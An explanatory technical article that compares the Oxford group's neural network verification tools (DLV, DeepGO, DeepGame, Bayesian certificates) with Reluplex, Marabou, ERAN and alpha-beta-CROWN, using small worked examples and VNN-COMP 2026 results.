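# The Kwiatkowska group's neural network verification methods compared with other approaches

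## What neural network verifiers prove, and how the main tools do it

Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements about how a trained neural network behaves. Testing runs the network on individual inputs, whereas a verifier tries to prove that the network behaves correctly on every input in a region, which is usually infinite, or to find an input there on which it does not. Interest in such proofs grew after researchers reported in 2013 that imperceptible changes to an image can make a classifier give a wrong answer.

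Marta Kwiatkowska's group at the University of Oxford built DLV, DeepGO and DeepGame, some of the first tools for this problem. Later it worked on certificates for Bayesian neural networks, whose weights follow a probability distribution instead of being fixed.

A *specification* is the statement that a verifier tries to prove, namely that the outputs meet a given condition for every input in a given set. The most common is *local robustness*, which requires that every input within a given distance of one chosen input get the same class. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) measures that distance by the largest change to any single coordinate. On an image, a distance of 8/255 allows every colour value of every pixel to change by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The *margin* is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any other class, so a positive margin means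 a correct decision. A verifier can prove local robustness around a correctly classified input by proving that the margin stays positive for every input within the given distance.

A verifier is *sound* if it never reports a false specification as proved. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every case with a proof or a counterexample. The two properties are independent. For example, a program that answered "undecided" to everything would be sound but not complete.

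*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), a review with Oxford co-authors, distinguishes four kinds of guarantee. A Boolean guarantee is a proof or a counterexample. An approximate guarantee bounds a quantity from one side, while an anytime guarantee bounds it from both sides, with bounds that converge as the computation runs. A statistical guarantee gives a stated tolerance for error instead of a proof. Reluplex, Marabou, ERAN and alpha-beta-CROWN, described below, offer Boolean or approximate guarantees. The survey lists the methods behind the Oxford tools under converging bounds. Randomized smoothing gives statistical guarantees.

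### A margin with two ReLUs

Most verifiers work best on networks built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes max(0, z), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The rest of such a network consists of weighted sums, which are easy to reason about, so the difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs.

Take a network with one input x, two ReLUs and two classes. The right class always scores 1.5 and the other scores ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), which makes the margin

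m(x) = 1.5 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x).

The chosen input is 0 and the distance is 1, so the specification is that m(x) > 0 for every x in [-1, 1]. This is easy to check by hand because the two ReLUs add up to the absolute value of x, so the margin never falls below 0.5. Large networks have no such shortcut, so a verifier has to compute a bound.

The crudest way to bound the margin is to bound each ReLU separately. Over [-1, 1] each lies between 0 and 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 - 1 - 1 = -0.5. This bound is correct, but because it is negative, it neither proves the specification nor supplies a counterexample. The two ReLUs cannot both equal 1, because their inputs are x and -x, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for this relation.

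Linear bounds keep the link. On [-1, 1], ReLU(x) never exceeds the straight line (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(-x) never exceeds (1 - x)/2. With the two lines in place of the ReLUs, x cancels:

m(x) ≥ 1.5 - (x + 1)/2 - (1 - x)/2 = 0.5.

This proves the specification. Splitting the problem at x = 0 also proves it. For x ≥ 0, the first ReLU equals x and the second equals 0, so the margin is 1.5 - x, which is at least 0.5. For x ≤ 0, the margin is 1.5 + x, which has the same minimum. The split creates two problems, but neither contains a ReLU.

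The first two calculations use *bound propagation*, which computes limits layer by layer for a whole set of inputs. *Branch and bound* splits an undecided problem into cases and bounds each one until all are settled. The linear bound happens to be exact in this tiny example, but in a deep network, every ReLU whose input can take either sign adds some slack, which builds up from layer to layer. The main tools differ largely in how much they rely on tighter linear bounds and how much on splitting the problem into more cases.

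### Reluplex and Marabou

Reluplex searches for a violation of the specification, here an x in [-1, 1] with m ≤ 0. If the search rules out every candidate, the specification holds. The search uses the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for each variable, chosen so that all the equations hold, and brings out-of-range variables back into range one at a time by changing others. ReLUs are not linear, so Katz and colleagues represent each one by two variables, its input and its output, and temporarily allow the output to differ from the ReLU of the input.

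In the example, the search can start with x and both ReLU outputs at 0, which makes the margin 1.5, above its permitted maximum of 0. Simplex lowers the margin to 0 by raising the outputs, say to 1 and 0.5. Every linear constraint now holds, but both ReLUs have input 0 and should therefore output 0. Reluplex repairs the first ReLU by changing x to 1. The second ReLU's input is then -1, so its output has to drop to 0, which raises the margin to 0.5, above the maximum again. Repairs like these can repeat in a cycle. Once Reluplex has repaired the same ReLU a set number of times (five in the experiments), it splits on that ReLU.

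In one case, the first ReLU's input is at least 0. Then -x is at most 0, so the second ReLU is fixed at 0 without a further split. The margin m is 1.5 - x, and m ≤ 0 is impossible. The other case rules out m ≤ 0 in the same way, which completes the proof.

A single split settled both ReLUs, and the method depends on this happening often, because a naive encoding of n ReLUs can produce 2^n separate linear problems. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the derived bounds fixed all the rest. They prove the procedure sound and complete for exact arithmetic, but the proof doesn't cover the floating-point arithmetic their program uses.

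They also argue that the underlying problem is NP-complete, meaning that a proposed solution is quick to check and that every other problem with this feature reduces to it. Checking is the easy half: given a supposed violation, run the network on it. For the hard half they turn any 3-SAT formula into a network. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations by "or". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The network computes "not x" as 1 - x, and a clause with the parts p, q and r as

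y = 1 - ReLU(1 - p - q - r),

which is 1 if at least one part is 1, and 0 if none is. A last neuron adds up the clauses, and the output condition requires the sum to equal their number. Inputs that meet the condition are exactly the solutions of the formula.

Network inputs are real numbers, so the construction must also exclude values like 0.5. The version printed in the paper does not, because it outputs 0 at 0.5 and its constraint permits that output. Requiring x - ReLU(2x - 1) = 0 repairs this, since on [0, 1] the equation holds only at 0 and 1. A fast method for every verification query would therefore also be a fast method for 3-SAT and everything else in NP. The theorem is about the worst case. It doesn't give a specific running time or show how hard it is to verify the networks people actually train.

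Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had used a lookup table of over 2 gigabytes to choose among five advisories, such as "clear of conflict" and "strong right", and were exploring 45 small networks as a replacement. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, which cannot rule out faults at untested inputs.

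Most of the ten specifications covered large regions of the input space. Two required that the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for 42 networks, taking about 7.8 hours across all the networks for one and 3.5 hours for the other. A limit on the "clear of conflict" score for a distant, slow intruder took much longer to prove. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks in about 110 hours, with 1.5 million splits, and timed out on the other four. After 11 hours, Reluplex found an input for one network on which its advice contradicted the lookup table. Local robustness took longer to prove for larger input perturbations. At one of the five points tested, the proof took 6 seconds for a perturbation of 0.01 and four hours for 0.1.

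This was a large advance in 2017, when general-purpose solvers failed on most of a set of much simpler queries about two of the same networks. The times are now outdated. At VNN-COMP 2026, the latest round of the field's annual competition, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, mostly within seconds (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

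Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, began as a rewrite from scratch. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac et al., 2024) describes a tool that still searches over cases but handles each one differently from Reluplex. It first computes linear bounds for the whole network and feeds them back into the search. On the example, this step alone gives 0.5, and no split is needed. If the bounds leave a case open, the tool uses a procedure called DeepSoI instead of Reluplex's repairs. DeepSoI adds up how badly the current trial values violate the ReLUs, tries to reduce that total to zero, and picks the next split by its effect on the total.

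Marabou can also write out a proof for a separate program to check. In the case x ≥ 0 of the example, the proof would be the equation m + x = 1.5, which cannot hold if m is at most 0 and x is at most 1. The proof for a real network is a tree of such contradictions, one for each case. Marabou cannot yet produce proofs when it solves in parallel. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou placed second at VNN-COMP 2023 and had the best score of any tool that ran without a graphics processor (GPU).

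### ERAN and its abstract domains

ERAN, from ETH Zurich, computes bounds first, using a technique from program analysis called abstract interpretation. The analyser runs a program on a shape that contains all the inputs in question, and enlarges the shape wherever the exact result would be too complicated to store. An "abstract domain" is a family of permitted shapes. According to *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021), the AI2 framework was the first to apply the idea to neural networks, using boxes, zonotopes (symmetric bodies with flat faces) and general polyhedra. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) presents ERAN's DeepZ, which uses zonotopes with approximations made for neural networks.

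The most influential of ERAN's domains is DeepPoly. In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) combine polyhedra with intervals, so that each neuron has only four bounds: a lower and an upper number, and a lower and an upper linear expression in earlier neurons. For a weighted sum, both expressions are the sum itself, so no precision is lost. For a ReLU with input z between l and u, the output is z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0. If l < 0 < u, the upper expression is the line u(z - l)/(u - l), and the lower one is either 0 or z.

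The numerical bounds come from back-substitution, which *Automatic Tensor-level Execution of Abstract Interpreters for Neural Networks* (2025) describes step by step. To find a neuron's lower bound, the verifier starts with that neuron's lower expression. It replaces each earlier neuron in the expression with that earlier neuron's lower expression if the coefficient is positive, or its upper expression if the coefficient is negative. It repeats this layer by layer until only inputs remain, then substitutes the inputs' limits.

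In the example, both ReLUs enter the margin with a minus sign, so the method substitutes their upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 - x)/2. The x terms cancel, and the result is 0.5. Inserting numbers at the hidden layer would give -0.5 again. Waiting until the substitution reaches the input makes the result more precise but takes more computation. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) identifies back-substitution as the main bottleneck of the analysis.

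DeepPoly is incomplete, so a negative lower bound neither proves nor disproves the property. ERAN also contains slower methods, RefineZono and RefinePoly, that refine the DeepZ or DeepPoly bounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) classifies these as complete.

### alpha-beta-CROWN

The linear bounds of CROWN work much as DeepPoly's do, and Marabou's developers treat the two as one analysis. Alpha-beta-CROWN adds numerical optimisation to improve such bounds, inside a branch and bound that runs many cases in parallel on a GPU. Alpha and beta each stand for a set of adjustable numbers. Their roles can be seen in the same small network with a different specification, that the margin never exceeds 2.

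An upper bound on the margin needs lower bounds on the ReLUs. For any slope α between 0 and 1, ReLU(x) is at least αx, and likewise ReLU(-x) is at least -α'x. Together they give

m(x) ≤ 1.5 + (α' - α)x.

With α = 1 and α' = 0, the bound over [-1, 1] is 2.5, which is too loose to settle whether the specification holds. Equal slopes tighten the bound to 1.5, which is enough to prove it. DeepPoly chooses its slopes by a rule of thumb, whereas alpha-beta-CROWN searches for good ones by gradient ascent, a step-by-step method like the one used to train networks. Every permitted slope gives a valid bound, so the search can stop at any time and the result is still sound.

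The β's deal with splits. Suppose the tool has split on the first ReLU and is working on the case x ≥ 0, where the margin is 1.5 - x. Plain bound propagation still lets x range over all of [-1, 1] and returns 2.5, because x = -1 counts although the case excludes it. Here one could simply shorten the interval. In a deep network, though, the split usually concerns an inner neuron, and no simple range of inputs expresses it. Wang, Zhang and Xu (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, add a term βx with β ≥ 0. In this case x is never negative, so the term can only raise the expression, and the upper bound stays valid:

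m(x) ≤ 1.5 - x + βx.

At β = 1 the x disappears and the bound is 1.5. Earlier tools solved a linear program for every case to get the same effect. Wang and colleagues report that their version of branch and bound ran up to a thousand times faster than those tools.

Later versions add constraints that tighten the bounds, and use an exact integer-programming solver on small networks. A 2025 addition discards parts of a case that it has already shown to be safe. This cut running time by more than half on one family of control problems, the team reports in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

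### The tools in 2026

VNN-COMP runs all its entrants on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct proof or a correct counterexample earns 10 points, a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. The best tool on each benchmark gets a score of 100 and the others get a proportional share. The regular track had 24 benchmarks in 2026, so the maximum total was 2400.

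Thirteen tools took part. alpha-beta-CROWN won with a score of 2344.0 and solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular problems, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. Vibecheck came second with 2278.6 and gave no wrong answers in the regular track. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, came third with 1813.6.

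An entry called SuperSimple, which does no splitting, gives some idea of how much splitting helps. It looks for counterexamples with a standard attack, then tries CROWN bounds with optimised slopes. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is a little unfair to SuperSimple, because the designers of some benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN can prove.

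The scores deserve some caution because the right answer is usually not known beforehand, and a tool then loses points for a false "proved" only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, against 123 for alpha-beta-CROWN. ACT placed tenth overall and gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had removed nearly all the images on which an attack succeeded, and they warn that it may not expose unsound verifiers. ACT's result may be a real advance or a bug, and it would score the same either way. The winner also gave one incorrect answer, on a benchmark designed to test soundness. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs from every tool as a longer-term goal.

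The Oxford tools, Marabou and ERAN are all absent from the 2026 table, as they were in 2025. The competition therefore provides no current comparison of these tools with alpha-beta-CROWN, although several entries use DeepPoly-style linear bounds.

The 94% solve rate is also a poor guide to robustness queries in general, because the benchmarks are a mixture and every problem has to fit a time budget. Before proposing one of the hardest benchmarks, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 local-robustness queries, with up to 1,000 seconds for each. The six networks had been trained in a way meant to make such proofs possible, but 2,994 queries still timed out, using about 830 hours of running time without an answer. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust at the stated distance.

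| Images and distance | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

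CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is easy by present standards, but certified accuracy on it at 8/255 is only about 35%. Faster verifiers would hardly change that, because even if every timeout at this distance turned out to be a proof, the figure for the first network would still be below 37%. Certified accuracy is low mainly because the networks misclassify over 40% of the images and have real counterexamples near many of the others. The verifier matters much more at 2/255, where proving the unanswered queries could raise the wide network's certified accuracy from 60% to almost 75%.

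## DLV, DeepGO and DeepGame, and the objection that they do not scale

Reluplex and the tools that followed it analyze a network's neurons, so they need more computation as the network grows. The Oxford group's tools instead change an input in various ways, run the network on the results, and rely on an assumption about how the network behaves between the tested points. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, made the case for this approach when solver-based tools could handle only a few hundred hidden neurons and state-of-the-art networks had millions. The computation needed to search over inputs depends mainly on how many input dimensions may change. The search also needs no equations for each type of layer, so it can handle sigmoid or softmax layers as easily as ReLUs.

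### DLV

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) presented DLV, the group's first tool. The user supplies a region around an input and a set of *manipulations*, fixed changes such as adding a set amount to some pixel values. DLV applies manipulations one after another until they lead out of the region, and checks the network's classification after each step. If the classification never changes, DLV reports it as safe for that region and those manipulations.

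The search may step over a misclassification. Suppose the margin is |x| - 0.2 and a manipulation moves x from -1 to 1. The margin is 0.8 at both ends but negative between -0.2 and 0.2. Huang and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee only for *minimal* manipulations, steps so fine that checking both ends reveals any class change in between. With minimal steps, an exhaustive search finds a misclassification if there is one. They call this completeness because they think of the method as a search for misclassifications. In the terms used for the other verifiers, this property is soundness, and DLV is unsound if its steps are too large.

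For images, the natural minimal step is one level on the scale of 0 to 255. This makes the search finite but too large to complete. Images in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits have 784 pixels, so if each pixel can stay the same or move one level up or down, there are 3^784 images to check, or about 10^374.

DLV therefore works layer by layer. It translates each manipulation in one layer into a series of finer manipulations in the next, using Z3, a program that decides whether logical formulas (here about real numbers) can be satisfied. A theorem shows that safety in the deeper layer implies safety in the shallower one. However, the theorem requires the finer steps to reproduce the original manipulation exactly, and in practice this made the steps so small that the computation became impractical. DLV instead requires only that the original manipulation's target lie in the box between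 two consecutive steps no further apart than a chosen precision, and the theorem doesn't cover this weaker condition.

Checking deeper layers can expose errors that DLV makes at the input layer. In one example, a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs classifies points as above or below a curve. DLV checks the square that extends by 1 in each direction from the point (3.59, 1.11). At the input layer, it tests the point and eight neighbours. All nine get the same class, so DLV reports the decision as safe, even though the class changes within the square. DLV then selects two of the 20 neurons in the first hidden layer and varies their values in finer steps. One of these steps maps back to an input point of the other class. However, the weaker condition does not guarantee that the next layer will expose such an error.

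DLV assumes that a human would give every point in the region the same class. The decomposition.al blog post *Thoughts on “Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks”* welcomes the layer-by-layer idea but asks what this assumption could mean in a hidden layer, where each point is a list of neuron values that hardly any human could classify.

Huang and colleagues tested DLV on an MNIST network with 600,810 parameters, starting from the 21,632 values of its first hidden layer. When DLV could change up to 150 of these values, it found a different classification for most images after changing no more than 100, in at most several minutes. With a limit of 40, it could check the whole network and report safety at every layer.

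The largest test used VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. DLV could change 20,000 of the 3,211,264 values in the second layer. With 6,346 changes, it got one street sign classified as a "bird house", and it reported another sign as safe. Trying every combination of 20,000 values is infeasible, so DLV divides the values into groups called features, assumes that the features are independent, and searches them separately. Twenty values with two settings each have about a million combinations, but if they form ten independent features of two values each, only 40 tests are needed. For VGG16, DLV also went through the features in a single order. This search can miss a class change that requires a particular combination of features, so "safe" here means only that DLV found no class change. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for verification is exponential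 in the number of features and prohibitive for larger images.

### DeepGO

DeepGO replaces the assumption about step sizes with a *Lipschitz constant*, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. Ruan and colleagues show that all the common layer types have such constants. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid K for the network.

Let w be the quantity to minimise, such as the margin. Once DeepGO has computed w at a point y, it knows that at every other point x

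w(x) ≥ w(y) - K|x - y|.

On a graph, this bound is a pair of lines that fall away from the tested point on both sides with slope K. Between two neighbouring tested points a and b, the lines meet at the height

(w(a) + w(b))/2 - K(b - a)/2,

and w cannot go below this height anywhere between them. With several tested points, the bound looks like the edge of a saw. DeepGO next tests the point under the lowest tooth, which splits that tooth into two higher ones.

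The margin from the previous section, 1.5 - |x| on [-1, 1], gives an example with K = 1.2. The margin is 0.5 at both x = -1 and x = 1, so the lower bound is 0.5 - 1.2 = -0.7, which is negative and does not prove the specification. DeepGO next tests the lowest tooth, at x = 0, where the margin is 1.5. The two new teeth each reach down to (0.5 + 1.5)/2 - 0.6 = 0.4, which is positive and so proves the specification. The smallest value tested so far is 0.5, so the true minimum lies between 0.4 and 0.5. DeepGO stops when this gap is below a chosen tolerance.

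The smallest valid K in this example is 1, but multiplying the constants of the two layers gives √2 × √2 = 2. With K = 2, the same three points yield a bound of only 0. Two more tests, at -0.75 and 0.75, raise it to 0.375. Overestimating K therefore makes the method slower, but the result is still valid.

With several inputs, DeepGO nests the searches. For two inputs, it treats the minimum over the second as a function of the first, so each value it tries for the first input requires a full search over the second. If one search takes ten tests, n inputs take 10^n. An adaptive version saves some of this work by choosing among all the open searches at once. The errors of the nested searches only add up, so adding inputs reduces precision much less than speed.

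Ruan and colleagues compared DeepGO with Reluplex and SHERLOCK, a tool that combines gradient search with integer programming. The task was to compute a network's output range to within 0.01.

| Layers | Neurons | SHERLOCK | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 | 200 | 2.4 s | 13 min 58 s | 1.0 s |
| 1 | 500 | 17.8 s | timeout | 6.8 s |
| 1 | 500 | 7.6 s | timeout | 5.3 s |
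| 1 | 1,000 | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 | 250 | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

DeepGO's running times do not grow steadily with the number of neurons, which supports the group's argument. But every network had only two inputs, close to the best case for a nested search. Ruan and colleagues also trained their own networks on the SHERLOCK team's data and copied the rival tools' times from that team's paper. Those times came from a 23-core workstation, while DeepGO ran on a laptop. The comparison also put Reluplex at a disadvantage, because it answers yes-or-no questions and so needed a series of queries to find a range.

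The tests on MNIST used seven networks with 5 to 19 layers. Ruan and colleagues shrank the images to 14 × 14 pixels and let 8 of the 196 pixels take any value. For one image of a 0, the confidence in the right class stayed between 74.36% and 99.98%. No other class can score higher than that, so the decision is safe against any change to those 8 pixels. For an image of a 9, another network's confidence in the right class could fall to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe in every test.

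These results hold only if K is valid. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues propose estimating K during the run, by multiplying the steepest slope between neighbouring tested points by a factor above 1. They argue that the estimate exceeds the smallest valid K in the limit, when the tested points fill the interval, but a real run stops long before that. In the earlier example, |x| - 0.2, testing -1 and 1 gives 0.8 both times, so the observed slope and the estimated K are both 0, whatever the factor. The lower and upper bounds are then both 0.8, and the search ends, although the true minimum is -0.2. If the function is a margin, the search has declared a region with misclassified inputs safe, as DLV does when its steps are too large.

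In their 2018 survey, Huang and colleagues make the same criticism of CLEVER, which estimates a Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients. They note that its bounds are therefore statistical and that it has a soundness problem. DeepGO's result is a proof, up to its tolerance, if K has been proved, but only an estimate if K comes from sampling.

### DeepGame

Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, moved from yes-or-no questions to a distance called the *maximum safe radius*. This is the distance from an input to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. If the margin is 1.5 - |x|, the maximum safe radius at x = 0 is 1.5.

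DeepGame treats the search for this radius as a two-player game. One player picks a feature, and the other changes one value in it by a fixed step τ, up or down. The game ends when the class changes or the image leaves the permitted region. To find the radius, the players cooperate to reach a misclassification with the smallest change. In a competitive version, the first player tries to avoid misclassification, and the outcome measures the robustness of individual features.

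If an image at distance u is misclassified, the radius is at most u. DeepGame looks for such images with Monte Carlo tree search, which plays random games and explores the promising branches further. It computes lower bounds with A*, a shortest-path algorithm that always extends the route with the smallest sum of distance covered and estimated distance remaining. The estimate must never be too high, so DeepGame uses the current margin divided by a Lipschitz constant for the margin. The margin cannot reach 0 within a shorter distance. In the example above with K = 1.2, this gives 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, compared with a true radius of 1.5.

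Since the step size τ is fixed, the search visits only a grid of images, and the nearest misclassification may lie between grid points. For n pixels and Euclidean distance (the square root of the sum of squared changes), every image in the region is within √n × τ/2 of a grid point. For the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, that is 14τ. Wu and colleagues prove that the radius found on the grid exceeds the true radius by at most this distance, provided that the margin at every grid point in the region is large enough to rule out a class change within that distance.

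This condition is very demanding because a margin that rules out a class change within 14τ also rules one out at the next grid point, which is τ away. If the condition holds everywhere, all grid points have the same class as the original image, and the region contains no misclassification. The theorem can therefore certify a region as safe, but it cannot give, within the stated error, the distance to a misclassification inside the region. A smaller τ lets the certified region extend closer to the nearest misclassification, but it also adds grid points, whose number is exponential in the number of input dimensions.

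The lower bound proved hard to tighten in the experiments. For an MNIST image of a 4, the upper bound fell to 2.84 after a few iterations, while the lower bound was 0.012, less than 1/200 as large. Each iteration of the tree search took minutes, whereas an iteration of A* took minutes at first and up to hours once the tree had grown. With the number of iterations fixed, the gap between the bounds widened as Wu and colleagues allowed more of the image to change, from two features to all ten.

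DeepGame did much better as an attack. Using a version of A* that gives up the guarantee, it fooled an MNIST network by changing 6.1 pixels on average, in about 4 seconds per image. The Carlini-Wagner attack needed 7.1 pixels and 17 seconds. Wu and colleagues also attacked the winning entry in a competition to recognise traffic lights. The images have 37,632 input values, and changing about five of them was enough on average to change the class. Tree search made the network classify as green all 500 images that it had not already classified that way, with an average of 3.23 changes. These counterexamples are useful findings about a safety-critical network, and finding them requires no Lipschitz constant, but they do not prove robustness.

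### Many neurons or many free inputs

*Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) raises the scalability objection against the whole field, saying that on realistic models verifiers either run out of time or return no conclusion. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, applies the objection to DLV because its number of cases can explode on larger networks. The Oxford group can correctly reply that its tools run on very large networks, but the number of neurons is the wrong measure of difficulty for a search over inputs. According to the 2018 survey, DeepGO works with state-of-the-art networks, but only when few input dimensions may change.

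At ten tests per dimension, testing DeepGO's 8 free pixels would take 10^8 runs of the network without the adaptive savings, and testing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would take 10^784. Huang et al. and Ruan et al. both hoped that parallel computing would help, but at this rate a computer a million times faster could handle only six more pixels in the same time.

Verifiers that reason about neurons also take exponential time in the worst case. In practice, good linear bounds leave them few ReLUs to split, and they do not have to search over each free input separately. In the CIFAR-10 runs described in the previous section, alpha-beta-CROWN settled most queries with all 3,072 colour values free to vary. Local robustness, as usually defined, lets every input vary, so this difference is decisive for image classifiers.

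VGG16 shows that a network's parameter count is a poor guide to how well a verification method scales. VNN-COMP has a benchmark on the same architecture, with specifications that Ladner and colleagues describe as ranging from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 inputs. DLV's verdict that the street sign is "safe" concerns 20,000 hidden values and rests on an incomplete search. It would score no points in VNN-COMP because it is neither a proof nor a counterexample. The Oxford approach is also not required when only one pixel can change. *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports a method that approximates the outputs VGG16 can produce in that case, in about 25 seconds per pixel.

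If the Lipschitz constant is valid, DeepGO and DeepGame can stop at any time and still return a lower and an upper bound, which is one reply to the objection. But the bounds of 0.012 and 2.84 are too far apart to support a decision about most perturbations of interest. The feature is also no longer distinctive, because a user can bracket the maximum safe radius in the same way by running any sound verifier and an attack at different distances.

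The Oxford approach's generality was an advantage in 2018, when Reluplex and SHERLOCK accepted only ReLUs. That advantage has since shrunk, and alpha-beta-CROWN now proves specifications for small vision transformers. The Oxford approach can still analyse a network whose weights are secret, because it only needs to run the network. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues develop this idea in *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which introduces DeepAgn, a successor to DeepGO from Exeter and Liverpool. They prove that recurrent networks, which process sequences, also have Lipschitz constants when the inputs are bounded, and they find the maximum safe radius by repeating the search at different distances.

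DeepAgn keeps the nested search, so it is no better suited to problems with many free inputs. It also keeps the sampled K, which is a more serious problem when the weights are unavailable, because K cannot then be proved from them. Tests alone cannot prove K either, because for any finite set of tested inputs, some other network gives the same answers on all of them but a different class in between. The approach remains sound for a system with a handful of inputs and a K proved from its weights. The ACAS Xu networks are such systems, and Ruan and colleagues reported competitive times on them in 2018, but neuron-based tools are now fast on them too.

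## Guarantees in probability: the Bayesian work and randomized smoothing

Probabilistic guarantees can avoid some of the obstacles that DeepGO and DeepAgn face, but the probability refers to different things in different methods. In the Oxford group's Bayesian work, it refers to the network's weights, and a certificate gives the share of plausible networks that meet the specification. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input and counts the resulting classes. In this method, the probability is the risk that an unlucky sample of noise produced a false certificate.

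### What a Bayesian certificate states

Training a *Bayesian neural network* uses the data to update a prior distribution over the weights to a *posterior*, which gives more probability to weights that explain the data well. Each draw from the posterior is an ordinary network with fixed weights. To classify an input, one usually averages the class probabilities of many drawn networks and picks the class with the highest average.

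Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define *probabilistic safety* as the posterior probability that a drawn network meets the specification on the whole input set:

P_safe = Prob(f_w(x) is in S for every x in T).

Here T is the set of inputs, S is the set of permitted outputs and f_w is the network with the drawn weights w. Suppose, for example, that the margin is 1.5 - w|x| on [-1, 1] and w is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. A drawn network is safe if w is below 1.5, which is 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so probabilistic safety is 99.4%.

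High probabilistic safety does not guarantee that the averaged decision is robust. Suppose there are two classes, and 90% of the drawn networks give the right class a probability of 0.51 throughout the region, while the other 10% give it 0. Probabilistic safety is 90%, but the average probability is 0.459, so the averaged decision is wrong. Conversely, if every drawn network misclassifies a different small patch of the region, probabilistic safety is 0, but the averaged decision may be right everywhere.

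### Drawing networks or covering the posterior with boxes

The simplest way to estimate such a probability is to draw networks and verify each one. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, did this with DeepGO as the verifier. To get within θ of the true probability, except with a chance of γ, it is enough to draw more than

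ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

networks. They set both θ and γ to 0.075, which requires at most 292 draws. The number of weights does not appear in the formula.

DeepGO was the bottleneck. On a network with 512 hidden neurons that told ones from sevens, Cardelli and colleagues could vary only a single small feature of each image. For all ten digits, and for a traffic-sign network with 4.3 million parameters, they used gradient-based attacks instead of proofs, so those results measure resistance to known attacks.

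Wicker and colleagues wanted a lower bound that holds with certainty. Their method draws a set of weights, puts a box around it that lets each weight vary by a chosen amount, and runs bound propagation with both the inputs and the weights ranging over intervals. If the outputs stay within S, every network in the box is safe. If the safe boxes do not overlap, their posterior probabilities add up to a lower bound on probabilistic safety.

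In the example, a box extending two standard deviations on either side of the mean covers values of w from 0.6 to 1.4. The margin is at least 1.5 - 1.4 = 0.1 throughout this box, so the box is safe. It contains 95.4% of the posterior probability, and adding a second safe box, from 1.4 to 1.48, raises the bound to 96.9%.

This works much less well with many weights. If the weights are independent and Gaussian, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities for the individual weights. A box that extends two standard deviations either side of the mean contains 95.4% of the posterior for one weight, 63% for 10 weights and 1% for 100. Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks*, calculate that even three standard deviations cover less than 8% for 1,000 weights. Adding more boxes of the same size does not solve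 the problem, because the number needed grows exponentially with the number of weights.

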